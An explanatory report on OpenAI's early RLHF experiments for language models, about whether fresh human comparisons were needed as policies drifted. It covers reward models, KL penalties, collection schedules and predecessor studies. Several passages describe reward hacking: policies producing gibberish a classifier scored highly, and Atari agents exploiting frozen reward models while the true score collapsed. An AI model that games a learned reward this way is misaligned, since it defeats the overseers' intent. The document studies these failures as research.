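# Fresh human comparisons in OpenAI's first language-model RLHF experiments, 2019–2020

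## How comparisons train a language model, and why the model's drift matters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to do things that people can recognize as done well but cannot easily define with a formula, such as writing a good summary. People compare the model's outputs, a second network learns from their choices to score outputs, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher. OpenAI ran two early projects of this kind. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained models to continue stories in a given style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) concentrated on summarizing Reddit posts, used larger models, and supervised the people making the comparisons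 more closely. The RLHF Book, a current textbook, describes this sequence of stages as the early form of RLHF, which is now one part of a longer "post-training" process.

The language model changes during training, so its outputs gradually stop resembling the ones that people first compared. Both projects therefore faced the question of whether comparisons of the new outputs were worth paying for or whether the old comparisons were enough.

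### From one prompt to a reward model

In an example from OpenAI's plain-language account of the 2020 project, the prompt is a Reddit post by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who surfs and snowboards and wonders whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. The language model being trained is called the *policy*. It assigns a probability to every possible summary of the post, so sampling from it twice will usually produce two different summaries. Before reinforcement learning begins, the policy is identical to the *starting model*, and the rest of this report measures how far it has moved from there.

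In one summary on OpenAI's page, a man asks whether 28 is too late to start. In another, he asks whether it is too late "given I live in San Jose CA", which turns a detail he mentions in passing in the original into an obstacle. A labeller who reads both and picks the one without San Jose has made one *comparison*. In 2019 labellers picked the best of four outputs, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. In 2020 they picked the better of two. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier tried ratings from 1 to 10 but dropped them, partly because the ratings shifted during training as labellers got used to the changing policy's outputs.

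The *reward model* turns these choices into a score. It is a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, $r(x, y)$, for prompt $x$ and output $y$. Training adjusts it until its scores predict what labellers pick. For the four-way choices of 2019 the quantity to minimize was

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}\right]$$

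where $y_b$ is the output that the labeller chose. The fraction is a softmax, which converts four scores into four probabilities that add up to one. (The minus sign is missing from the formula in the 2019 paper, and Stiennon and colleagues dropped it too in the conference version of theirs. Without it, minimizing the loss would teach the reward model to predict the wrong answer.)

If the reward model gives the four outputs scores of 1, 0, 0 and −1, the exponentials of those scores are 2.72, 1, 1 and 0.37. The top output therefore gets a probability of 2.72/5.09, or 53%, and the bottom one gets 7%. The loss is 0.63 if the labeller picked the top output and 2.63 if they picked the bottom one. In the second case, the next update raises the bottom output's score and lowers the others. A reward model that gave all four outputs the same score would have a loss of 1.39 whichever one the labeller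 picked.

With two options the softmax reduces to the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which gives the 2020 loss:

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_i) - r(x,y_{1-i})\big)\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is the preferred summary and $y_{1-i}$ the other. Scores of 1 and 0 imply a 73% chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scored summary. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller does prefer it and 1.31 if not. Labellers in 2020 also marked their confidence on a nine-point scale, but the loss depends only on which summary they preferred.

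Predicting probabilities makes sense because people disagree about which output is best. When two of the 2019 paper's authors judged the same sets of four outputs, they chose the same one about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

These losses depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every output for a prompt doesn't change the loss. Each project therefore had to choose a zero point by convention. The 2019 project used the average score of the starting model's outputs, and the 2020 project used the average score of human-written summaries. More importantly, the losses contain no term for text that nobody compared, so the reward model's score for such text is an extrapolation.

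### Training the policy and measuring its drift

Once the reward model exists, it stands in for the labellers. The policy writes a summary of a new post, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights. Outputs that score better than expected become more probable and the rest less so, and PPO limits how far any one update can move the policy. Each summary written and scored is called an episode. The 2019 project ran 2 million episodes per policy and the 2020 project 1 million, but neither had more than about 65,000 comparisons for a task, so no person has judged most of the text that the reward model scores.

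PPO does not maximize the raw score. Both projects subtracted a penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

In this formula, $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability of the output under the policy and $\rho(y|x)$ is its probability under the starting model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the formula penalizes moving away from the starting model. Suppose a summary scores 2.0 and is 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the starting model. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, so at $\beta = 0.05$, the setting for the main 2020 runs, the penalty is about 0.5 and the net reward is about 1.5.

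Averaged over the policy's own outputs, that log-ratio is the *KL divergence* of the policy from the starting model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}\right]$$

This is the standard measure of drift in both projects. It is zero at the start of training and is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. One nat is a factor of about 2.7. For the task of continuing a story cheerfully, Ziegler and colleagues held the drift near 10 nats by raising $\beta$ when the policy had moved too far and lowering it when it had not moved far enough. Those continuations were 24 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), so 10 nats is about 0.4 per token, a factor of 1.5, and these modest shifts in word choice compound into passages that the starting model would very rarely have produced.

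KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from the starting model, but not how its behavior has changed. A policy 10 nats away may write better or worse summaries, and two policies at the same distance may have little in common.

The penalty rewards variety, which keeps the policy from settling on a single stock answer. It also keeps the policy close to the kind of text for which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In the 2019 style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task, because labellers judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

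How strong is this restraint? If PPO ran to perfection, the policy would settle at

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y|x) \propto \rho(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so each output keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. At $\beta = 0.1$ a one-point advantage in score multiplies an output's relative odds by $e^{10}$, again about 22,000. That is a leash with a good deal of slack in it. Real runs stop well short of this optimum, and Ziegler and colleagues measured a significant gap after 2 million episodes.

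OpenAI's researchers also tried training without a penalty for drift, in an experiment where a classifier of Amazon reviews replaced the human labeller. The policy produced strings such as "Love this ride instantly tightly", which the classifier rated, on average, as 99.97% likely to be positive. A bonus for variety, without the penalty, did not help.

There is a cheaper way to use a reward model, which needs no reinforcement learning at all. *Best-of-N* means sampling N outputs from the starting model and keeping the one with the highest score. Stiennon and colleagues treated this as a mildly optimized policy and computed its drift directly:

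$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{best-of-}N, \rho) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula follows from ranking outputs by score. Let $u$ be the fraction of the starting model's outputs that score below a given one. For a single random sample, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so for the best of $N$ samples it has density $Nu^{N-1}$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(Nu^{N-1})$ under that density. The average of $\log u$ is $-1/N$, so the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. For $N = 8$, this is 2.08 − 0.875, or about 1.2 nats.

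The derivation assumes that ties are negligible, and the formula can be badly wrong when they are not. If the starting model always gave the same answer, the best-of-8 drift would be zero, not the 1.2 that the formula gives. The bound in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) implies that the formula is a good approximation when the selected output is very improbable under the starting model, as is normal for a summary of a few dozen tokens.

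Drift under best-of-N grows slowly as N increases. Sampling 512 summaries and keeping the best gives only 5.2 nats, and reaching the 10 nats of the cheerful story continuations would take roughly 60,000 samples per prompt. Reinforcement learning can train a policy to produce outputs that sampling from the starting model would almost never produce.

### Scoring unfamiliar text

People compare the starting model's outputs, and the reward model learns from those comparisons. Training then changes the policy's outputs, so the reward model scores text unlike the text it was fitted to. Statisticians call this distribution shift. It is the central difficulty, and Ziegler and colleagues gave it as their reason for collecting labels during training.

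The shift here is worse than an accidental one because training pushes the model toward high scores, and some of the highest scores may be mistakes. If the reward model overrates some odd phrasing that never came up in a comparison, PPO will tend to make that phrasing common. Stiennon and colleagues warned that their reward model had limited capacity and was trained on few comparisons, from a fairly narrow range of summaries. OpenAI's page, in its passage on pushing a reward model too far, includes a third summary of the gymnastics post that begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Any labeller shown this next to the other two would reject it. This failure is called *overoptimization*, which means training so hard against a reward model that its score rises while quality, as people judge it, falls.

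Despite distribution shift, a reward model may keep ranking outputs correctly long after the policy has moved, if it has learned something general enough, such as what a happy sentence looks like. Experiments are needed to show whether this holds for a given task and amount of drift.

The KL penalty and fresh comparisons address the policy's drift in different ways. The penalty keeps the policy close to the text that people have already judged. It needs no new labels, but it also keeps the policy from reaching good outputs that are very different from that text. *Fresh comparisons*, meaning comparisons on outputs of the current policy or a recent one, add labels for the kind of text the policy now produces. Collecting them takes money and time, and they help only if the labellers can tell good outputs from bad ones. They would not have helped in the Amazon-review experiment, because the classifier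 supplied the labels and gave the gibberish high scores.

Both projects used the two remedies together, which makes it harder to credit either one. It also makes the drift figures harder to interpret. KL measures distance from the starting model, but once the reward model has also been trained on later policies' outputs, a policy can be far from the starting model and still close to labelled text.

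### Three ways to collect comparisons

In *fixed-dataset collection*, labellers compare only the starting model's outputs and finish before policy training begins. In *continuous collection*, labellers compare the current policy's outputs while it trains, and researchers retrain the reward model at intervals during the same run. In *batched collection*, researchers gather a large batch of labels, train a reward model, freeze it, and train a policy against it to completion. This cycle is called a *round*, and the next round begins with a new batch of labels that includes comparisons of the new policy's outputs. A project that stops after a first round on the starting model's outputs has done fixed-dataset collection, because fresh comparisons begin only in the second round.

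The 2019 and 2020 papers use "offline" differently. In 2019, "online" meant collecting comparisons continuously, and "offline" meant using a fixed dataset from the starting model. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they had moved entirely to "the offline setting", by which they meant collecting comparisons in batches and retraining on all the labels gathered so far. Their "offline" therefore includes the fresh comparisons that the 2019 definition excludes. In both uses, the reward model stays frozen while a policy trains. A reader who applies the 2019 definition to the 2020 paper will wrongly conclude that the later project never asked people about its trained policies' outputs.

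Only the 2020 project alternated between collecting batches of labels and retraining, although in a common summary both projects did. Ziegler and colleagues ran their 2019 experiments with continuous collection and fixed datasets, and recommended batches for future work at the end of their paper.

| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2019 | 2020 |
| Model sizes | 774 million parameters in the main runs | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters |
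| Tasks | Positive and descriptive story continuation; summaries of Reddit posts and of news articles | Summaries of Reddit posts, with news articles as a test of transfer |
| Form of comparison | Best of four | Better of two |
| Number of comparisons | Up to 20,000 per style task and 60,000 per summarization task | 64,832 |
| Starting model | Pretrained model, further tuned on books for the style tasks | Model already trained on human-written Reddit summaries |
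| Collection method | Continuous, tested against a fixed dataset | Batched |

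## What was believed before 2019: evidence from games, dialogue and imitation learning

In an appendix, Ziegler and colleagues wrote that they "initially believed online data collection would be crucial", where "online" meant continuous. They believed this firmly enough to ask their labelling contractor, Scale AI, for very fast turnaround even in the fixed-dataset experiments, which didn't need it. They gave distribution shift as their reason, but there was also experimental evidence, which four of the eight authors had helped produce. Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei had worked on a 2017 paper in which collecting every comparison at the start of training had worked poorly. Amodei and Geoffrey Irving had worked on a 2018 follow-up.

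### Comparing clips while an agent learns

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play seven Atari games and control eight simulated robots without access to the true score. A person watched two clips of the agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. They trained a reward model on these choices with essentially the same two-way loss as the 2020 project, except that the model scored each moment and the scores were added up over the clip. Playing, labelling and fitting the reward model happened at the same time, so the comparisons were collected continuously.

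The labelling rate fell as training went on. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an agent with random weights, before any training. After $T$ frames, the rate for the rest was proportional to

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000}$$

so it halved by 2 million frames and halved again by 6 million. In Atari, the random agent supplied only 500 of 5,500 comparisons, and the rate fell more slowly, reaching about a tenth of its initial value at 45 million frames. The Atari reward model also trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that old labels would not swamp new ones. Christiano and colleagues described the falling rate as a compromise. They wanted a good reward model from the start, but they also wanted it to adapt as the agent reached new situations.

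The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. In one variant, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In these tests a program stood in for the labeller and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so human error played no part. Each robot run used 700 labels, and the researchers averaged five runs. Each Atari run used 5,500 labels (5,000 for the variant with all comparisons collected at the start), and they averaged three runs.

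The paper plots the results as learning curves and gives no final scores in its text, but its discussion of the robot and Atari experiments singles out this variant's poor performance. Its one example is Pong, where the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots endlessly.

Christiano and colleagues attributed the failure to the change in the situations an agent meets as it improves. A reward model fitted to early play captures only part of the true reward, and an agent that maximizes that part can behave bizarrely. In Pong, the missing part was probably the reward for winning points, because early clips would show an agent moving its paddle at random, which loses many points and wins few. The researchers concluded that human feedback in general needs to be "intertwined with RL learning rather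 than provided statically".

This is good evidence about the games, because the variants had nearly the same number of labels and the labels were free of noise, so the difference must come mostly from when the researchers collected them. It is weaker evidence about language models. The game agents started from random weights, and clips of random play show almost nothing of competent play. A pretrained language model can write passable sentences before reinforcement learning begins, so comparisons of its first outputs already cover much of what matters. The 2019 project also penalized drift from the starting model, which would make no sense for an agent that starts by pressing buttons at random.

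Continuous labelling was also cheap in the games. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. But contractors worked at uneven rates, which could bunch their labels in a narrow part of the game, and the researchers blamed one contractor's departure from the usual schedule for irregular progress on a robot task called Hopper. Comparing four summaries of a Reddit post takes far longer than comparing two clips of Pong, so researchers working on language had more reason to worry about scheduling.

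### Training against a frozen reward model

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) started agents off with recordings of expert play and then used comparisons as before. The full schedule for each of nine games had 6,800 labels, with 500 at the start and 6,300 spread over training. A program supplied the labels in most of the experiments.

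In a test that bears on whether labelling can stop, they also froze the reward model from the best run on each game and trained a new agent from scratch against it. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though its reward model was fully trained from the first frame. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed, a clear case of overoptimization.

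Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the same pattern when they collected labels continuously, especially if the labels were noisy, but it was temporary. Once an agent exploited a loophole often enough, the behavior appeared in the clips sent for comparison, labelers preferred other clips, and the reward model changed. Exploitation persisted only when the feedback was frozen.

This result is more troubling than the 2017 one. The frozen reward model had learned from comparisons collected throughout an earlier agent's training, not just from random play. Those comparisons included the stage when that agent played well, yet a second agent still found errors in the model. Batched collection has the same weakness within each round, while the reward model is frozen. Another round can repair the damage, but only after someone has noticed it or paid for more labels. But the collapse was confined to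 the three games the researchers had added because they were hard to explore, so it doesn't show that frozen reward models fail in general, even in Atari.

### The older idea of labelling the learner's own mistakes

Researchers in imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert, had already met a version of this problem. A learner that has seen only the expert's behavior may make one mistake, land in a situation the expert never got into, and make more mistakes there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, noted that an error rate of $\epsilon$ in the expert's situations can lead to as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, that is up to 100 mistakes, or one at every step. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), runs the current learner,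 asks the expert what to do in each situation the learner reaches, adds the answers to the earlier data, retrains on all of it, and repeats. Under suitable conditions, the number of mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to $T$. Collecting fresh comparisons is similar because people label what the current policy produces. But DAgger's expert supplies the correct action, whereas a labeller who compares four summaries can only pick the best of them, even if all four are bad. The policy also learns from the comparisons only through a reward model, which the policy can exploit, so DAgger's guarantee does not carry over. Ziegler and colleagues did not cite DAgger, and the resemblance alone is not evidence that it influenced them.

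Some dialogue researchers did ask people for the right answer. *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback* (2018) describes a system in which users talked to the current model and corrected its record of what they wanted at each turn. The corrected dialogues then went into the training data for the next round of supervised learning. Ziegler and colleagues mentioned a similar project from 2019, in which Hancock and colleagues asked people what a chatbot should have said. These methods are closer to DAgger than RLHF is, but they need people who can produce a good answer as well as recognize one.

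### Dialogue experiments with large batches

Even if a learner needs new labels as it changes, it may not need them at every step. In *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016), Li, Miller and colleagues tested this with a question-answering bot at Facebook AI Research. In one simulated task, the bot read a short story about people moving between rooms and answered questions such as where Mary was. A scripted teacher replied to each answer and rewarded half of the correct ones. The researchers varied how many exchanges the bot completed between updates and found that this hardly affected its accuracy.

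They then made each batch as large as the whole dataset. The bot trained on a batch until it stopped improving, and only then did the updated bot answer questions for the next one. Two of the training methods gave very different results:

| Training method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the rewarded answers | 74% | 87% | 90% | 96% | 96% | 98% |
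| Predict the teacher's reply | 99% | 96% | 100% | 30% | 100% | 29% |

The second method failed because of the fresh data. Once the bot answered nearly every question correctly, the next batch contained too few negative replies to learn from, and the model began predicting the same reply every time. Its accuracy fell, the following batch was more balanced, and the bot recovered before collapsing again. Balancing the types of reply in the training data fixed this, and so did making the bot answer at random half of the time, though a quarter of the time was not enough. So collecting labels on the current policy can leave too little contrast between the labels to train on, a problem that the game experiments had not brought out.

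Li and colleagues also compared their imitation results with earlier ones by Jason Weston, a co-author, who had trained bots once on fixed datasets. The answers in each dataset came from an artificial answerer that was right a set fraction of the time. A bot trained on the data reached 59% accuracy when 1% of the answers were right, 81% when 10% were, and 99% when 50% were. A fixed dataset was therefore nearly sufficient if enough of its answers were right. That suggests a reason why pretrained language models might need fresh labels less than game agents do, though neither Weston nor Li and colleagues tested the idea on a reward model.

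In the study's simpler experiment with real people, the bot first trained on 1,000 questions with known answers, then answered 10,000 more, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk replied to its answers in their own words. Accuracy rose from 33% with the initial examples alone to about 44% when the bot also learned from both rewards and replies. This experiment had only one round, so the finding that batches work as well as continuous updates comes only from the simulations.

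Ziegler and colleagues cited Li and colleagues' paper when they too came to prefer batches. It supports the narrow point that labels can be somewhat out of date without doing much harm. However, Li and colleagues had no reward model of the RLHF kind. The teacher judged the bot's actual answers, and the bot never trained for millions of episodes against a frozen approximation of the teacher, so the failure that Ibarz and colleagues saw in Atari could not have occurred in that form.

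### A summarization reward from old ratings

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) was the most direct challenge to the need for fresh labels, but it came too late to affect the starting assumptions of Ziegler and colleagues, who were working at the same time. Both teams summarized news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Böhm and colleagues collected no new ratings for their reward model and instead used existing ratings of summaries of 500 articles. Each article had five summaries, four from older summarization systems and one written by a person. Five crowd workers had rated each summary on a three-point scale.

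Böhm and colleagues averaged the ratings of overall quality, then trained some reward models to predict the rating itself and others to predict which of two summaries had the higher rating. The second kind used the same logistic formula as in RLHF and generally worked better. Five summaries per article make ten pairs, so 500 articles gave at most 5,000 pairs, about a twelfth of the number of comparisons used in the largest summarization runs of Ziegler and colleagues.

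Böhm and colleagues then trained summarizers against the learned reward. People rated the resulting summaries above those of the best supervised systems and those of systems trained to maximize ROUGE, a standard measure that counts the word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one. They also found that people rated fewer than half of the summaries that scored well on ROUGE as good, so ROUGE was a weak baseline.

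The ratings in this study were even less fresh than those in fixed-dataset collection, because they covered only other systems' summaries. The mixture of sources may have helped, since five summaries from different origins probably vary more than five samples from one model. A reward learned once from these old ratings was still enough to improve a summarizer. Böhm and colleagues did not train a second version with ratings of the new summarizer's outputs, so their experiment does not measure how much better a reward model with fresh labels would have done.

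## How the 2019 system collected labels during training, and what the style tasks showed

Ziegler and colleagues compared policies trained with continuous label collection to policies trained on fixed datasets, a test that Böhm and colleagues did not run. For the continuous runs, they built a system that synchronized labelling, reward model training and PPO.

### The label schedule

The system tied the number of labels to the progress of training. Before PPO episode $n$ could begin, it needed

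$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N_\pi}\right)^2\right)$$

labels. $N_\pi$ is the total number of episodes, 2 million. $N_0$ is the number of labels collected before training, all on the starting model's outputs, and $N$ is the total by the end. If $N_0 = N$, nothing remains to be collected once training begins, and the formula describes fixed-dataset collection.

Take $N$ = 60,000, the size of the largest summarization runs, and assume that $N_0$ was 10,000:

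| Share of episodes completed | Labels due | New labels per 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 50 |
| 25% | 31,875 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 47,500 | 25 |
| 75% | 56,875 | 12.5 |
| 100% | 60,000 | 0 |

Of the 50,000 labels collected during training, 37,500 came from the first half and 12,500 from the second, including only 3,125 from the last quarter. These proportions are the same for any value of $N_0$ because they depend only on the squared term. Christiano and colleagues also reduced their labelling rate as their game agents trained, but never to zero. The 2019 system collected the fewest labels at the end of training, when the policy had had the most time to move away from the starting model.

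If labels ran short, training paused until more arrived, so slow labelling could not leave the policy training on too few labels. To make pauses rarer, the system kept at least 1,000 queries waiting with the labellers. They normally answered a query in about 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's announcement of the project, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). The queue made the labels slightly stale because the system requested comparisons before the schedule required them. At the opening rate in the example, 1,000 labels correspond to 20,000 episodes, so each request would come about 1% of the run early.

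The system trained the reward model once before the first episode and 19 more times during the run, at evenly spaced label counts. Each time, it went back to the starting model, attached a new random final layer, and made a single pass through all the labels collected so far. One pass limited overfitting, and starting over meant that no reward model trained on the same label twice. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, had kept only the latest 3,000 labels in their Atari experiments.

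The researchers had hoped to train the policy and the reward model as one network, which would have saved computation and might have made the reward model harder to exploit, but several attempts failed. There were far more episodes than labels, so keeping the shared network good at both writing and scoring required many passes through the same labels, and it overfit.

Replacing the reward model mid-run could also have changed the scale of the scores, and so the relative strength of the KL penalty. To prevent this, the system rescaled each new reward model so that its scores for the starting model's outputs had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

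The reward model was refit at evenly spaced label counts, and labels came in fastest at the start, so most refits came early. In the schedule above, 14 or 15 of the 19 fall in the first half of training, depending on whether the last one coincides with the end of the run. The last refit that could still affect the policy comes about 77% of the way through. Even with "continuous" collection, the policy trains against a frozen reward model for the remaining 450,000 or so episodes, though the KL penalty still applies. Ibarz and colleagues had seen Atari agents keep exploiting errors in a frozen reward model.

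Most queries showed labellers four outputs from the same policy. At a constant rate, the system also sent validation queries, with two outputs from the starting model and two from the current policy. The share of validation queries in which labellers chose one of the current policy's outputs gave a running estimate of progress, starting from an expected 50%. The researchers could then add these labels to the reward model's training data. They were probably especially useful there because, unlike labels on four outputs from one policy, they directly compared the current policy with the starting model.

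### A simulated labeller

To study the method with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the labellers with the Amazon-review classifier described earlier. The true reward was the classifier's log odds that a text was positive, so a continuation with a 50% chance scored 0 and one with a 99% chance scored 4.6. The simulated labeller always picked the continuation with the highest reward. The policy was a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, held near 8 nats of drift. The researchers repeated each run with five random seeds.

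Some policies trained directly on the classifier's score. Others trained on a reward model that had learned from the simulated labeller's choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, the second group did nearly as well as the first. Early in training, the learned reward model sometimes sped up progress, as Christiano and colleagues had also found.

The researchers did not specify whether the simulated labeller in this experiment judged outputs from the starting model or from the current policy. Their description fits either, so the result is not evidence for or against fresh comparisons.

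Because the reward in this experiment was known, the researchers could estimate the best possible score for a given amount of drift from the starting model by drawing many continuations from that model and reweighting them. After 2 million episodes, PPO still scored below this optimum, and longer training closed most of the gap. At 2 million episodes, then, too little PPO training seems to have lowered the score more than errors in the reward model did. The main human-labelled runs used the same number of episodes, and a policy that stops short of the optimum has less opportunity to exploit errors in the reward model.

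### Happy and descriptive continuations

In the two style tasks, the policy extended a book excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens by 24 tokens. For the *sentiment* task, labellers chose the most positive and happy continuation. For *descriptiveness*, they chose the one with the most plentiful and vivid physical detail. The researchers wanted labellers to see something close to a whole sentence, so they showed only continuations with a period between the 16th and 24th tokens and cut the text at that period. During PPO, a continuation without such a period got a fixed reward of −1.

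One excerpt ends with three characters at a police station counter, where a senior constable is studying some papers. The starting model continued it with ordinary dialogue, such as a request to speak to the officer. The policy trained for sentiment had the constable smile and wave them in.

The sentiment instructions also told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. One night a bug reversed the sign of the reward, while the KL penalty still kept the text fluent, and the policy learned to write sexually explicit continuations of even innocent excerpts. The researchers were asleep and did not notice until training had finished. They later suggested letting any labeller stop a run, which implies that labellers were seeing the outputs at the time. If so, fresh comparisons made the problem worse, because accurate labels trained the reward model to give explicit text low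 scores, which the bug turned into high rewards.

To compare policies fairly, the researchers had to control drift, because runs with the same penalty coefficient $\beta$ but different random seeds could end up at quite different distances from the starting model. They set a KL target of 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness and adjusted $\beta$ after each update:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t,\rho) - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\ -0.2,\ 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

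If the target is 10 nats and the policy has drifted to 11, the error $e_t$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ rises by 1%. The clipping limits each change to 2%.

The final evaluation used 1,024 book excerpts, with two continuations of each excerpt from each of the two policies being compared. Three labellers each picked the best of the four continuations, and the policy with the majority of votes won that excerpt. The table gives the percentage of excerpts each policy won, with the policy trained on 5,000 fixed-dataset labels listed first.

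| 5,000 fixed-dataset labels against | Sentiment | Descriptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 88–12 | 86–14 |
| Policy trained on the review classifier | 77–23 | Not tested |
| 20,000 fixed-dataset labels | 48–52 | 47–53 |
| 5,000 labels collected continuously | 50–50 | 48–52 |

On the style tasks, collecting fresh comparisons during training made almost no difference, and neither did using four times as many labels. Performance dropped only with fewer than 5,000 labels. The source of the labels mattered far more. The policy trained on a few thousand human choices easily beat the one trained on a classifier's predictions of whether a review was positive.

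With 1,024 excerpts, sampling error alone gives each percentage near 50 a margin of about 3 points either way, so 48–52 is consistent with no difference or with a small advantage for fresh comparisons. Differences between training runs add more uncertainty. Ziegler and colleagues called these differences the largest source of variance and left error bars off their plots because they had no estimate of it. They attributed the poor performance of a descriptiveness policy trained on 2,500 labels to randomness in reinforcement learning. Such randomness could also hide a real advantage in another run. The results make a large benefit from fresh comparisons unlikely in these two tasks, but a benefit of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed.

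The evaluation also used the same pool of labellers as the training data, which the researchers called "perilous" because a policy may learn the labellers' quirks. This casts more doubt on the 88% result than on the 50% tie, because both policies in the tie had the same opportunity to learn those quirks.

### Possible reasons for the tie

The researchers suggested that fresh comparisons may have added nothing because style tasks need very little data. They cited a 2017 finding by their co-author Alec Radford and others that a model trained only to generate text can learn to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples. On this view, the pretrained model already represents whether a sentence is happy. The comparisons only have to teach the reward model to use that feature, which works equally well on the trained policy's sentences.

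The tie between 5,000 and 20,000 labels fits this explanation but gives it limited support, because all 20,000 labels were comparisons of the starting model's outputs. The tie shows that more labels of that kind add little, but not whether labels on different text would add more. The simulated experiment also seems to conflict with the explanation, since the researchers reported near-parity for 20,000 to 60,000 queries with no labelling noise. The two results can be reconciled, because the policy in the simulation was much smaller and the researchers measured it on the classifier's exact score, which can reflect differences too small to change a majority vote.

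Limited drift could also explain the tie. The KL controller held both policies at a set distance from the starting model, perhaps within the range where the first reward model was still reliable. But even 6 nats, the distance in the descriptiveness task, is not trivial, since by the best-of-N formula it corresponds to picking the best of about 1,100 samples. Fresh comparisons also did no better in the sentiment task, at 10 nats, than in descriptiveness, though comparing different tasks is weak evidence of what more drift would do within either one.

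The outputs were also short and easy to judge. A sentence of at most 24 tokens has little room for defects that the reward model fails to detect, and a labeller can judge whether it is happy from the sentence alone. A summary in the 2019 project could be up to 75 tokens long and had to be true to a text of up to 500 tokens. Fresh comparisons did appear to help with summaries, but summarization differed from the style tasks in length, difficulty and how the researchers controlled drift, so the comparison does not show which of these differences mattered.

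Another possibility is that the two sets of labels were not very different. Suppose the continuous style runs followed the schedule described above, with 5,000 labels in total and an assumed $N_0$ of 1,000 collected before training. Because the system kept 1,000 queries waiting, it would have requested 2,000 comparisons, two-fifths of the total, before the policy changed. Apart from the validation queries, it would have sent the last of the 5,000 halfway through training. A queue of 1,000 was negligible in a run with 60,000 labels, but it would have been a fifth of the total in a run with 5,000. A smaller $N_0$ would give a similar result, and a larger one would make the two sets more alike.

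The evaluation may also not have been sensitive enough to separate two good policies. When both write cheerful sentences, the choice between them is partly a matter of taste. Pairs of labellers agreed on the best of four sentiment continuations only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The trained policy still beat the starting model 88–12, but this much disagreement would push any smaller difference toward 50–50.

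The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the researchers ran each style task at one output length and one KL target, and compared the two collection methods at only one label count. Repeating the sentiment task with both methods at a KL target of 20 or 30 nats would show whether limited drift was the reason. Generating longer continuations at the same drift per token would test the effect of length.

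### The released code and labels

OpenAI's *lm-human-preferences* repository (2019) contains human labels from the main experiments and code for training a reward model on existing labels and a policy against that model. It has no code for generating labels, and the paper describes the release as covering only fixed-dataset collection. Anyone repeating the comparison with continuous collection would have to rebuild that part of the system and hire labellers.

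The release also differs from the published experiments. OpenAI tested the code only on the 124-million-parameter model, but the labels compare outputs of the 774-million-parameter one, so a user who combines the two trains a policy on comparisons of another model's text. Other settings changed too. In *Preference learning for ABC music generation*, gwern (2019) patched the code to produce Irish tunes. The lines that the patch replaced included the code's original settings for descriptiveness: 4,992 fixed-dataset labels, a KL target of 6 nats, and 1 million episodes, half the number in the paper.

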